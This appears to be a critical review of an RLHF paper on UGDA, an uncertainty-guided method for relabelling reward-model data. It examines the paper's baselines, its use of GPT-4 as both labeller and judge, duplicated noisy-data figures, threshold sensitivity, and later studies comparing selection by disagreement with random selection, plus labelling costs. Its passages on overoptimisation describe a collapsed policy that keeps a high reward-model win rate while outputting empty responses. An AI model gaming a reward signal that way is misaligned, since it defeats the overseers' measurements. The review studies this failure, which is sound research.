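The baselines are also surprisingly weak. With 2B reward models, PPO without new labels only equalled the supervised model on the helpful test, and LCB and UWO did worse. This contradicts the paper's claim that every policy trained with reinforcement learning significantly outperforms the supervised model. Coste and colleagues had found UWO much more effective, so better tuning might have narrowed UGDA's lead. The paper gives gold scores only at the end of training, so readers can't tell whether the PPO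 policy improved and then overoptimised, which is the failure UGDA is meant to fix, or learned very little.

### GPT-4 as labeller and judge

GPT-4 also compared responses from the UGDA policy with those from each baseline. Sun and colleagues repeated these comparisons for each of the four gradient projection sizes they tried. The table shows the average of the four results. The remaining comparisons were ties.

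| Opponent | 2B: UGDA wins | 2B: UGDA loses | 7B: UGDA wins | 7B: UGDA loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54% | 24% | 56% | 21% |
| LCB | 49% | 34% | 59% | 18% |
| UWO | 50% | 29% | 54% | 27% |
| RLR | 52% | 27% | 54% | 27% |

UGDA won more often than it lost in all 32 comparisons, the most consistent result in the paper. However, GPT-4 judged these comparisons and also provided the ratings used to train UGDA's reward models. The rating and judging prompts both cover correctness, helpfulness and harm. A policy that had learned GPT-4's preferences would win here even if people didn't share them. RLR also used GPT-4's labels, so it had a similar chance to learn those preferences, but the influence filter may pick samples that are more effective for learning them.

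The judging prompt tells GPT-4 to ignore the order of the two responses and their length. The paper doesn't mention showing each pair in both orders, which would have been a better safeguard than an instruction.

The printed examples, all from one conversation in which a user asks what black culture is, illustrate the concern about length. None of the ten answers contains any information about it. With 2B reward models, the PPO policy avoids the question in 28 words, and the UGDA policy rejects stereotypes and praises empathy in 45. Sun and colleagues describe UGDA's answers as more comprehensive and the PPO and LCB policies as reluctant to answer, but in this conversation UGDA's policy is just as reluctant and uses more words. Its response resembles Sample G, the refusal of a harmless request that fits none of GPT-4's five ratings.

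Results on three public benchmarks, all for policies trained with 2B reward models, give some evidence from outside Anthropic's data. One of the benchmarks, MT-Bench-101, tests multi-turn conversation.

| Method | AlpacaEval, length-adjusted | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.4 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| PPO | 11.7 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| LCB | 12.8 | 8.8 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
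| UWO | 12.4 | 9.2 | 12.9 | 5.5 |
| RLR | 13.1 | 8.9 | 11.8 | 5.4 |
| UGDA | 14.2 | 10.7 | 13.6 | 6.1 |

UGDA comes first in every column, but by small margins. On AlpacaEval, it leads the next best method by 1.1 points with the length adjustment and 1.5 without it, but a win rate near 11% on 805 prompts has a margin of error of about 2 points. On Arena-Hard, which has 500 prompts, the lead is 0.7 points and the margin of error is about 3. The benchmarks also rank the baselines differently from the gold reward model. LCB and UWO beat the supervised model on all three but had lower gold scores than it did on the helpful test, so at least one of these measures is a poor guide to the differences between methods.

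### Accuracy of the reward models

Sun and colleagues also measured how often each method's reward models scored the response people had chosen above the one they had rejected. This is their only test of a policy or reward model on Anthropic's data that uses human choices directly.

| Method | 2B, helpful | 2B, harmless | 7B, helpful | 7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 62.3% | 62.7% | 65.2% | 64.8% |
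| LCB | 64.8% | 63.9% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| UWO | 66.8% | 65.7% | 69.6% | 66.8% |
| RLR | 66.4% | 66.1% | 69.2% | 69.2% |
| UGDA | 69.3% | 68.5% | 72.1% | 71.2% |

UGDA beats the best baseline by 2.0 to 2.5 points. The paper does not give the number of test pairs, but with 2,000 pairs each accuracy would have a margin of error of about 2 points. The appendix also states that most baselines do worse than random guessing with 7B reward models. The published accuracies contradict this, since the lowest is 64.6%.

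This is also the test that the influence filter is most likely to have distorted. The filter's validation examples come from the test sets, so UGDA favours policy samples whose gradients match those of the chosen test responses. The accuracy test then measures how well the reward models recognise those same responses. The reward models never train on the test responses, so the effect may be small, but the lead is only 2 points and the baselines had no such help. The gold scores and GPT-4 comparisons on Anthropic's data may have the same problem, while the public benchmarks should not.

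On RewardBench, which also lies outside Anthropic's data, UGDA's 2B reward models beat the baselines in ordinary chat, hard chat and safety, but not in reasoning. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because few of the selected samples involved reasoning. The influence filter could partly explain the shortage, because its validation set covers only helpfulness and harmlessness. A sample that would mainly improve the reward model's judgement of maths or code is unlikely to score highly for influence.

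### Training on flipped preference pairs

To test robustness to bad labels, Sun and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 20% of the preference pairs used to train the reward models. UGDA again had the highest gold scores. With 2B reward models, it scored 0.75 on the helpful test and 0.73 on the harmless test, while the best baselines scored 0.60 and 0.57. With 7B reward models, it scored 0.81 and 0.83, while the best baselines scored 0.67 and 0.72.

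The paper also concludes that the flipped pairs hurt UGDA less than the baselines on most measures, but the average gold scores give little support to this. Across the four tests, UGDA's score fell by an average of 0.075 and RLR's by 0.068. With 2B reward models, the UWO baseline scored higher on the helpful test after a fifth of its training pairs had been flipped (0.60, compared with 0.56 or 0.51 before). Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so this rise is probably noise.

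The GPT-4 comparisons from this test are unreliable. Sun and colleagues report four sets of wins, ties and losses, one for each baseline. Three of the four are identical, to the first decimal place, to sets from the test with clean data:

- 53.2% wins, 23.3% ties and 23.5% losses, which appears under PPO in the clean test
- 47.8%, 22.3% and 29.9%, which appears under UWO
- 52.9%, 20.6% and 26.5%, which appears under RLR.

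New policies and new comparisons would almost never reproduce three such sets exactly. Most likely, someone copied the clean results by mistake. Until the figures are corrected or explained, these comparisons don't support any conclusion about robustness, including the paper's claim that UGDA did even better with noisy data than with clean data.

### Removing one filter at a time

The ablation compares full UGDA with three variants that choose samples at random, by variance alone or by influence alone. It covers both tests and both sizes of reward model. Sun and colleagues show the gold scores in a bar chart without giving values, and conclude that removing either filter "will partially hurt the performance".

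This part of the experiment should show whether disagreement is useful for selection, but Sun and colleagues don't say whether the single-filter variants kept a quarter of the samples, as the two filters together do, or half. If the variants kept half, they trained on twice as many relabelled samples as full UGDA. That would normally be an advantage, but the paper's results for different thresholds suggest that it could have been a handicap.

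### Sensitivity to the filter thresholds

In the main experiment both thresholds are 0.5. A filter keeps 30% of its samples with a threshold of 0.7 and 70% with a threshold of 0.3. Sun and colleagues tried all nine combinations of these three values, with gradient projections of 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions.

On the helpful test with 2B reward models and 8,192 dimensions, the score ranged from 0.43 to 0.80 depending on the settings. This spread of 0.37 is larger than the 0.32 gap between the best and worst methods in the main results. Some settings left the policy well below the supervised model's score of 0.62.

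The scores at the main experiment's own thresholds are even more troubling, because they don't match the headline results.

| Result | 2B, helpful | 2B, harmless | 7B, helpful | 7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGDA, main results | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| UGDA, 8,192 dimensions | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| UGDA, 4,096 dimensions | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| RLR | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

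The main results are higher in all four columns. The paper doesn't give the projection size used for them, so they may come from a smaller projection or from different runs. UGDA's average lead over RLR depends on which results are used. It is about 0.16 in the main results, 0.05 with 8,192 dimensions and 0.01 with 4,096. On the helpful test with 7B reward models, RLR beats both threshold runs.

Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, but the two projection sizes allow a rough estimate of the noise. Projection adds only a small error to the influence scores at either size, so the two versions should select similar samples. Across the 36 matching scores, both sizes average 0.67, so neither is better overall, but the two scores for the same setting differ by 0.13 on average and by 0.34 in two cases. If most of that difference is chance, the error in a single comparison between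 UGDA and RLR can easily be as large as the gap being measured. UGDA leads in all four columns of the main results, which is some reassurance, but these are not four independent tests because the helpful and harmless scores come from the same policies.

One pattern in these results is too strong to be noise. The next table shows it, averaged over both tests, both reward model sizes and both projection sizes.

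| Both thresholds | Share of samples relabelled | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 49% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 9% | 0.83 |

UGDA's policy improved as it relabelled fewer samples. When it relabelled 49% of them, the policy did worse than the supervised model, whose two scores average 0.60. Stricter selection leaves samples with higher variance and influence, which might explain the trend. But labels on less useful samples should help a little or not at all, and here they appear to have made the policy worse.

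The retraining step may be responsible. It leaves out the original preference pairs, so each additional relabelled sample could make the reward models forget more of what they learned from those pairs. Relabelling a random 9% of the samples would separate this effect from the effect of better selection. If a random 9% also did better than a random 25%, the improvement would come partly from less retraining. Sun and colleagues tested random selection only at 25%.

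### Later work on the same loop

No independent replication of UGDA appears to exist as of December 2026. *RewardUQ* cites it but compares uncertainty estimates without any reinforcement learning. More recent methods for keeping reward models up to date have not used UGDA as a baseline. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) feeds the policy's internal activations to the reward model and updates the reward model's scoring layers at every training step. This method needs no new labels and raised length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.9 to 6.1 points over ordinary reinforcement learning.

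UGDA's idea of combining uncertainty with usefulness to the policy has reappeared in reinforcement learning from stored data. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) labels a small part of a fixed dataset, trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to fill in the rest. For labelling, it selects steps whose reward is uncertain and which lie on a path the policy could take towards states that currently look valuable. As with UGDA's influence filter, the reasoning is that reducing uncertainty about situations the policy will never reach does not improve the policy.

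The closest later test of the whole loop comes from Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*. Part of it uses the helpful half of Anthropic's data. Their method also selects responses, gets new labels, retrains the reward model and then trains the policy, but it has only one reward model and no ensemble. Instead, it looks for conflict between the reward model and the starting policy. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the conflict for response y is

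|(r(x, y) − mean reward) / (SD of rewards) − (log π(y | x) − mean log π) / (SD of log π)|,

where the means and standard deviations (SD) are over the eight responses. If a response's reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its log-probability is 0.5 below average, its conflict is 2.0. Averaging the conflict over the eight responses gives a score for the prompt. For roughly normal values, that score would be about 1.1 if the rewards and log-probabilities were unrelated, and about 1.6 if they ranked the responses in exactly opposite orders. All eight responses go to the labeller when this score exceeds a threshold and the two rankings are also sufficiently different.

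Conflict has two advantages over UGDA's variance. It avoids the offset problem by subtracting each prompt's mean reward, and it could reveal an error that every reward model shares, such as a high score for a needless list that the starting policy would rarely write.

Liu and colleagues started with a 6.9-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model, each trained on 30% of the helpful data. For comparison, they labelled the same number of randomly chosen responses at each threshold. The results below use GPT-4o's labels. A separate reward model scored the final policies, and PPO without new labels scored −2.32.

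| Conflict threshold | Chosen by conflict | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.35 | 0.24 |
| 1.2 | 2.18 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 3.31 | 1.06 |

Random relabelling helped a lot here, whereas it did almost nothing for most of the baselines in the UGDA experiment. Choosing samples by conflict helped by about 2 points more at every threshold. The labeller and the final judge were different models, so this experiment avoids the biggest weakness of UGDA's GPT-4 comparisons. Using labels from the judging reward model gave almost the same scores, 3.36 and 1.03 at the highest threshold.

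A higher conflict threshold selects fewer responses for UGDA, and the random samples were shrunk to match. Scores with random samples still rose from 0.24 to 1.06 as the threshold increased. Liu and colleagues attribute UGDA's improvement at higher thresholds to better targeting, but that cannot explain the rise with random samples. Retraining on fewer responses seems to have helped in itself, and it may have helped UGDA too. The table gives no error bars, so chance could account for part of the rise.

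## Whether selection by disagreement beats random selection

Sun and colleagues' ablation includes no scores comparing UGDA's variance filter with random selection, so the case for the filter depends on other experiments. Those experiments date back to 2017, and their results conflict.

### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues compared choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement with choosing them at random, and changed nothing else in the method. The random version still had three reward predictors and collected comparisons throughout training. On simulated robotics tasks they used 700 labels and averaged five runs, and on Atari games they used 5,500 labels and generally averaged three. The labels were based on the true reward, so they contained no human error.

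In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) say the ensemble's choices helped in around three quarters of tasks, or about 11 of 15 (eight robotics tasks and seven games). If selection made no difference, 11 or more improvements would still occur about 6% of the time, so the evidence is suggestive at best. Christiano and colleagues thought it would be better to ask the question with the highest expected value of information.

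Disagreement nevertheless became the standard way to choose questions in simulated control. *B-Pref* used it for every method in its main comparison, and *SURF* (2022) used it with three reward models in all its experiments. *PRIMT* (2025), which gets its feedback from foundation models, still picks the pairs with the highest ensemble variance. Experiments that use the same selection rule throughout provide no evidence for that rule, and other parts of the method can have large effects. For example, Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald (2022), in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement throughout but also trained the reward model to predict the results of the robot's actions. With 50 labels, this raised performance on a four-legged walking task from 38% to 83% of that achieved with the true reward.

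*PEBBLE* directly compares uncertainty-based selection with uniform random selection, using ten runs per task. Uncertainty-based selection did better on the four-legged robot and generally on the harder manipulation tasks. It made little difference on easy manipulation tasks, such as closing a drawer, and brought no gain on two simpler walking and running robots. On the four-legged robot, choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement and choosing them by the entropy of the predicted preference both beat random selection.

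### Reward models fine-tuned from one language model

The reward models in that work were small networks trained from scratch, whereas language reward models get most of their abilities from a pretrained model. Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement still helps in that case. They fine-tuned their main reward model from a 417-million-parameter version of DeepMind's Gopher. Each ensemble member started with its own random output layer, and training updated all its weights. Each member also trained on its own random half of the data, with every comparison counted twice.

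The data were about 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries, with the labels hidden. At each step, Gleave and Irving drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of one, until they had 4,096 labels. They tried four ways of choosing the one:

- at random
- by how close the predicted preference was to 50%
- by Thompson sampling, which picks a random member and takes the comparison to which it gives the highest reward
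- by the variance of the members' predicted preferences.

Over five training seeds, none of the other three selection methods significantly beat random selection. The same was true with 1,024 labels and on comparisons of news summaries, which the training data did not include.

This could have happened because the uncertainty estimates were poor, because the selection rules used them badly, or because all the comparisons were about equally informative. To find out, Gleave and Irving trained a model on the full dataset and used it in place of the labellers. They then knew the true preference probability for every pair, so they could measure each prediction's error exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error.

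A correlation this low limits how well selection by variance can find large errors. Suppose variance and error are both roughly normal with correlation c. If the selected items average i standard deviations above the mean in variance, their errors average c · i standard deviations above the mean. Picking the highest of 16 gives i = 1.77, so with c = 0.25 the chosen comparison's error is on average only 0.44 standard deviations above the mean. UGDA's ensemble also has three members, but its variance filter keeps the upper half of the samples, for which i = 0.80. With the same correlation, the errors of those samples would average 0.20 standard deviations above the mean. The correlation may be higher on policy samples from late in training, as it was on the responses that Adv-RM found, but Sun and colleagues did not measure it.

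Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they were all fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning needs fewer labels because it stays close to that model, but this also keeps the members alike. They suggest pretraining several language models, and estimate from the trend that ensembles of thousands of members might also be enough.

The experiment may have been poorly suited to detecting a benefit from selection by disagreement. Training the 417-million-parameter model on the whole dataset brought its accuracy to only 61.8% (±3 points), so better selection had little room to improve on random choice. Gleave and Irving also warn that selecting from a fixed pool of comparisons may understate the benefit, because newly generated pairs could be more informative than any in the pool.

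### Choosing among newly generated responses

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested selection with new pairs and found a large gain. For each prompt, Google's Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses, which makes 4,950 possible pairs, and an algorithm chose one pair to label. A reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons labelled the pairs in place of people. The reward model being trained was an ensemble of ten small networks that took the output of a frozen Gemini Nano as input.

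Dwaracherla and colleagues kept Gemini Nano fixed. To measure progress, they sampled 100 of its responses to each test prompt, took the one that the learned reward model scored highest, and used the simulator to estimate how often people would prefer that response to an ordinary Gemini Nano response.

The best algorithm was double Thompson sampling. It draws one ensemble member at random and takes that member's favourite response, then draws members until one has a different favourite. The labeller compares the two responses. This rule also uses disagreement, but only about which response is best, so it may not choose the pair with the highest variance.

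| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Q | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| R | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| S | −1.0 | −3.0 |

The first member predicts a 57% chance that P beats Q, and the second predicts 38%. For R beating S, they predict 12% and 88%. The variance rule picks R and S, although both members give them low scores. Double Thompson sampling picks P and Q, the two that the members score highest.

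Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match what random pairs achieved with 30,000. The variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the variance rule selects informative pairs whether or not the information helps to find good responses.

They also tried choosing high-scoring responses with a single reward model and no uncertainty estimate. Double Thompson sampling clearly beat this, so its advantage did not come only from selecting high-scoring responses. Disagreement between small networks on one frozen language model was therefore useful, which complicates Gleave and Irving's explanation because these networks have even more in common than fully fine-tuned copies of the model do.

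### Separating online learning from disagreement

The strongest positive result comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in March 2026. Their policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the choices. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and 1,000 others for the final evaluation. They compared four algorithms.

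| Algorithm | Who writes the responses | Which pair gets a label | When the policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Random | After all the choices |
| Periodic | Latest policy | Random | After every 25,600 choices |
| Online | Current policy | Random two of 16 | After every 64 choices |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Highest-variance pair of 16 | After every 64 choices |

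With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed algorithm matched what offline RLHF achieved with 200,000. This tenfold gain comes from both online learning and choosing pairs by disagreement. Disagreement alone accounts for the gap between the online and information-directed algorithms. On the paper's win-rate curves, all three alternatives do much better than offline RLHF, and the information-directed algorithm clearly does best. Asghari and colleagues conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided selection each bring enormous gains, but give no figure for either.

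Online learning here also involves more than training on fresh responses. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every reinforcement signal. Their online policy also learns from the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, whereas the offline policy learns from random pairs.

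Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms is cleaner, though not perfect. The information-directed version replaces the linear output layer with a small network and adds the 100-member ensemble, but the small network did not improve the other algorithms. A larger problem is that the online algorithm trains the policy on the same pair it sends for labelling, and the information-directed algorithm trains in a similar way. Choosing by disagreement therefore changes which responses the policy learns from, as well as which labels the reward model gets. In UGDA, selection affects only the reward models' training data.

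The variance rule's success is also surprising, since it had fallen behind in the 2024 experiment. This may be because the policy now improves during training. When Gemini Nano stayed fixed, its 100 responses always included poor ones for the ensemble members to disagree about. An improving policy writes fewer poor responses, so more of the disagreement is about good ones. Asghari and colleagues did not include double Thompson sampling, which would have tested this explanation.

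The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. To get it, Asghari and colleagues fitted each win-rate curve with

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of choices and a and b are fitted constants. They then extended both curves until 1 million choices for the information-directed algorithm matched 1 billion for offline RLHF. The experiment stopped at 200,000, so the offline curve had to extend 5,000 times beyond the data.

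Small errors in b matter a lot when extrapolating that far. For the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 choices to 1,000-fold at 1 million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed algorithm as for offline RLHF. If it were 1.8 times as large, the gain at 1 million choices would be about 230-fold.

The simulator that supplied the labels also judged the final policies, as in the 2024 experiment. The results therefore measure how quickly each algorithm learned the simulator's preferences, including its mistakes.

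### Selection by entropy and reward margin

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, reported the strongest negative result. They used an online version of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Instead of training a reward model, DPO treats

r(x, y) = β · log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

as the reward, where π is the policy and π₀ is the supervised model, and then applies the Bradley–Terry loss to it. With β = 0.1, if the chosen response has become twice as likely as it was under the supervised model and the rejected one half as likely, the margin is 0.14 and the predicted preference is 53%. Training increases the margin. In the online version, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, a judge labels some of the pairs, the policy trains on them, and the cycle repeats.

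The selection rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy has the highest entropy, estimated as the average of −log π(y | x) over its responses. It then keeps the pairs with the largest gap in DPO reward. Neither step measures ensemble disagreement. Entropy is high when many answers are plausible, and it also tends to be high when answers are long, because each additional word lowers the probability of the whole response. Choosing large reward gaps favours pairs the policy is already confident about. A variance rule would often skip these pairs, because the ensemble members are likely to agree about them.

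Oh and colleagues tested four policies with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model (DeBERTa) to GPT-5, and each judge both labelled the pairs and scored the final policy. Random choice had the higher average win rate over three seeds in 17 of 27 comparisons. It was ahead in all six comparisons with GPT-5 models as judges.

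| Judge | Task | Policy | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5 | Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | Instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

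These are win rates against the supervised model, so 50% means no improvement. In the last three rows, the policies trained on selected pairs were about as good as before training. Selection by this rule seems to have been worse than random selection there, and each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long.

Selection by disagreement did seem to prevent some collapses, in which a policy keeps winning comparisons but loses its general abilities. When Gemma-2B trained on random pairs for harmlessness, its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one reward model as judge and by 12.4 with another. With pairs selected by disagreement, accuracy barely changed. The standard deviations for random pairs were 15.9 and 14.1 points, so the drops probably came from one or two bad seeds out of three.

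In one Gemma-2B run that collapsed, responses averaged 206 characters at first, but by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty. The judge, a reward model trained for safety, still gave the policy a win rate above 70%.

The protection did not extend to every task. On general instructions, with Skywork as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-2B lost more than 9 points on average whether pairs were selected by disagreement or at random. With DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.4 points with pairs selected by disagreement and gained 1.1 with random ones.

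### How the results can all be true

| Experiment | Chosen from | Chosen by | Labels from | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots and games, 2017 | Ten times as many pairs as needed | Ensemble variance | True reward | Better in about three quarters of tasks |
| Reddit summaries, 2022 | 16 existing comparisons | Ensemble variance and two other rules | People | No significant gain |
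| Fixed Gemini Nano, 2024 | 100 new responses per prompt | Disagreement about the best response | Reward model | About a tenth of the labels |
| Gemma 9B, 2026 | 16 new responses per prompt | Ensemble variance | Reward model | Better, by an unstated amount |
| Online DPO, 2026 | New responses to many prompts | Entropy and reward margin | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent gain |

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because Oh and colleagues tested a different rule. Their result is evidence against choosing by entropy and reward margin, but it has little bearing on ensemble disagreement. Gleave and Irving's result does bear on it, since one of the rules they tested was ensemble variance.

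A more likely explanation is that the two Google experiments involved choosing between responses to the same prompt, whereas the two negative ones involved choosing among different prompts. Two random responses to one prompt often have nearly the same content, so a label on them adds little information, and selecting by disagreement helps to avoid such pairs. A random set of prompts is already varied, and selecting prompts by uncertainty can make it less so, as happened when BALD kept selecting the same Reddit posts. The pilot by Afrin and Shihab also involved choosing among prompts, but it was too small to settle the question.

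UGDA ranks single responses to different prompts, which is the less promising of the two approaches. Choosing within a prompt does not guarantee success either. Melikidze and colleagues did this with small reward networks on a frozen language model, much like the Google experiments. Their most uncertain pairs made worse datasets than pairs with a large expected gap in quality.

A larger pool contains more extreme cases. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, and if those pairs were independent, the highest variance among them would be 2.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.8 for the highest of 16. Pairs that share a response are not independent, so the real advantage is smaller. There would be no advantage if the variance were unrelated to what the reward model needs to learn.

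Updating the uncertainty estimate during selection keeps labels from going to questions that earlier labels have already answered. Asghari and colleagues update their estimate after every 64 choices, while UGDA makes its whole selection from one set of variances. But updating cannot explain the difference from Gleave and Irving's results, because they also kept training their ensemble during selection.

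Oh and colleagues' own explanation is that strong pretrained models need so little steering that almost any sample of their responses will work. This does not fit the other experiments well. Gemma 9B is larger than any model they tested and still benefited from selection by disagreement, while Gleave and Irving's much weaker model did not.

The source of the labels might matter more. A simulator applies one fixed scoring function, which may be easier for another language model to learn than the varied preferences of many people. The simulator in the 2024 experiment was noisy too, giving the same answer to a repeated question only about 62% of the time, so random noise alone is not the problem. Gleave and Irving also measured success by the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs of summaries, whereas the Google experiments measured how good the policy's responses became. Labels that help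 the reward model distinguish excellent responses from good ones could improve a policy without raising accuracy on ordinary pairs.

How the labels are used also matters. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, selecting uncertain pairs beat selecting random ones in most tests, but the judge's verdict replaced the reward model's prediction, so it was enough to find pairs that the model got wrong. In relabelling, a label is valuable mainly because training on it improves the reward models' predictions for other responses. Labelling a strange response may improve those predictions very little, even if the models' error on it is large.

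### The comparison that would separate the explanations

No published experiment varies the choice of prompts and the choice of responses separately while keeping everything else the same. Asghari and colleagues' online setup could be adapted to do this by running four versions with equal numbers of labels.

| | Random pair for each prompt | Highest-variance pair for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Random prompts** | Online algorithm | Information-directed algorithm |
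| **Prompts with most disagreement** | Selection of prompts only | Selection of both |

If only the choice of pair helps, UGDA should compare several responses to each prompt instead of ranking single responses. If the choice of prompts also helps, that would support UGDA's variance filter better than the experiments so far do. All four versions should train the policy on random pairs, so that the selected labels can affect the policy only through the reward model. People should score the results, or at least a judge that supplied none of the labels.

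Two more versions would test the other explanations. One would freeze the ensemble after the first few thousand labels and keep selecting with its old uncertainty estimates. The other would use Oh and colleagues' rule to show whether their negative result came from the rule or the setting.

Any gain might still come from something simpler than disagreement. Afrin and Shihab list controls for this, such as random samples with the same lengths or initial reward scores as the selected ones. If those do equally well, the ensemble was only finding long or difficult examples, which can be done with less computation. Their pilot also gives a rough idea of how many seeds a test would need. Disagreement beat random selection by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002 in its three seeds. If the true gain and its spread are similar, about eight seeds per version would give more than an 80% chance of detecting the gain.

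## What the procedure costs compared with fresh human preference data

Choosing samples by disagreement may reduce the number of labels a reward model needs, but it saves money only if the avoided labels would have cost more than choosing the samples. Sun and colleagues ran UGDA on eight 40 GB A100 GPUs, but they do not report running times, prices or the total number of labels. Any cost estimate therefore has to rely on the steps of the method and prices reported elsewhere.

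### The costs of each approach

| Cost | UGDA | Fresh human data |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None, since it reuses the training prompts | Writing or collecting new ones |
| Responses | None, since the first policy run produced them | At least two per prompt from a recent policy |
| Choosing what to label | Scores from every ensemble member, gradients for the influence filter | None, unless the team also selects |
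| Labels | GPT-4 calls or labellers' pay | Recruiting, instructing and paying labellers |
| Quality checks | Human review of some GPT-4 ratings | Test questions, repeated labels, rejected work |
| Training afterwards | Reward models and policy | Reward models and policy |

Training costs are similar in both columns. UGDA still needs human comparisons because its first reward models are trained on Anthropic's human preference pairs. It can replace only the next round of collection.

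A rough count of arithmetic operations shows which steps take the most computing. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass that trains an adapter on frozen weights takes about two more. UGDA's policy has 7 billion parameters and trains on each batch of samples four times. Generating a token, finding its probability under the supervised model and training on it four times therefore take about 14 + 14 + 4 × 28 = 140 billion operations. The table scales this total to 100 and assumes 2-billion-parameter reward models, gradients from two checkpoints and two epochs of retraining.

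| Step | Computation (first policy run = 100) |
|---|---|
| Scoring every sample with three members | 9 |
| Gradients for half of the samples | 6 to 20 |
| Retraining three members on a quarter of the samples | 9 |
| Second policy run, including scoring | 109 |

The gradients take 6 units of compute if they come from a reward model and 20 if they come from the policy. The second policy run takes by far the most compute, but random relabelling and fresh human data would need it too. Selection adds only the gradients and the scores from the second and third members, which together take roughly a tenth to a quarter as much compute as a policy run. The share is probably smaller in practice, because the policy generates text one token at a time, which is slower than the operation count would imply.

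Small heads on a shared transformer, like those in Asghari and colleagues' 100-member ensemble, would make scoring cheaper still.

The compute needed for selection depends on how many samples the ensemble scores, not on how many go to a labeller. UGDA scores four samples per label if it sends a quarter of them to a labeller, and about eleven if it sends 9%, as with the strictest thresholds Sun and colleagues tried.

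### Buying comparisons from people

Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how teams buy preference data. They find a vendor, agree on a contract and write detailed instructions that cover unusual cases. Vendors often schedule work in high demand, such as maths and coding, weeks ahead. A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Teams expect to throw out more of the early batches because of quality problems, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

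The delay also makes the data less useful. Lambert advises collecting preferences on responses from the current family of models, but the policy may have changed a lot by the time the last batch arrives. UGDA's samples come from the policy's own training run and are ready as soon as it ends.

Labelling itself can be quick. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" is singular or plural, and the people took one to two hours per 100 examples. At that speed, fifty people could label 10,000 examples in two to four hours each. Comparing long responses takes longer, but much of a six-week contract still goes to calibration and revision.

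Quality checks can more than double the price. The crowdworkers in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers also had to pay for work they discarded from those who failed their checks, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Carefully recruited local students were cheaper overall, at $68.75 per 100.

### What one label costs

The price of labelling depends heavily on who does it and how much they have to read. Four sources from 2026 give prices to compare with Lambert's estimates for preference data. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* covers a simple language task, and *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* covers hate speech in TikTok comments. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* covers opinions about particular features of a product or service. In *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers judged legal work by comparing pairs and by scoring it against a list of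 criteria.

| Source | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt | Under $0.01 |
| *JudgmentBench* | About $16 | Not given |
| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | $0.93 if usable | Not given |
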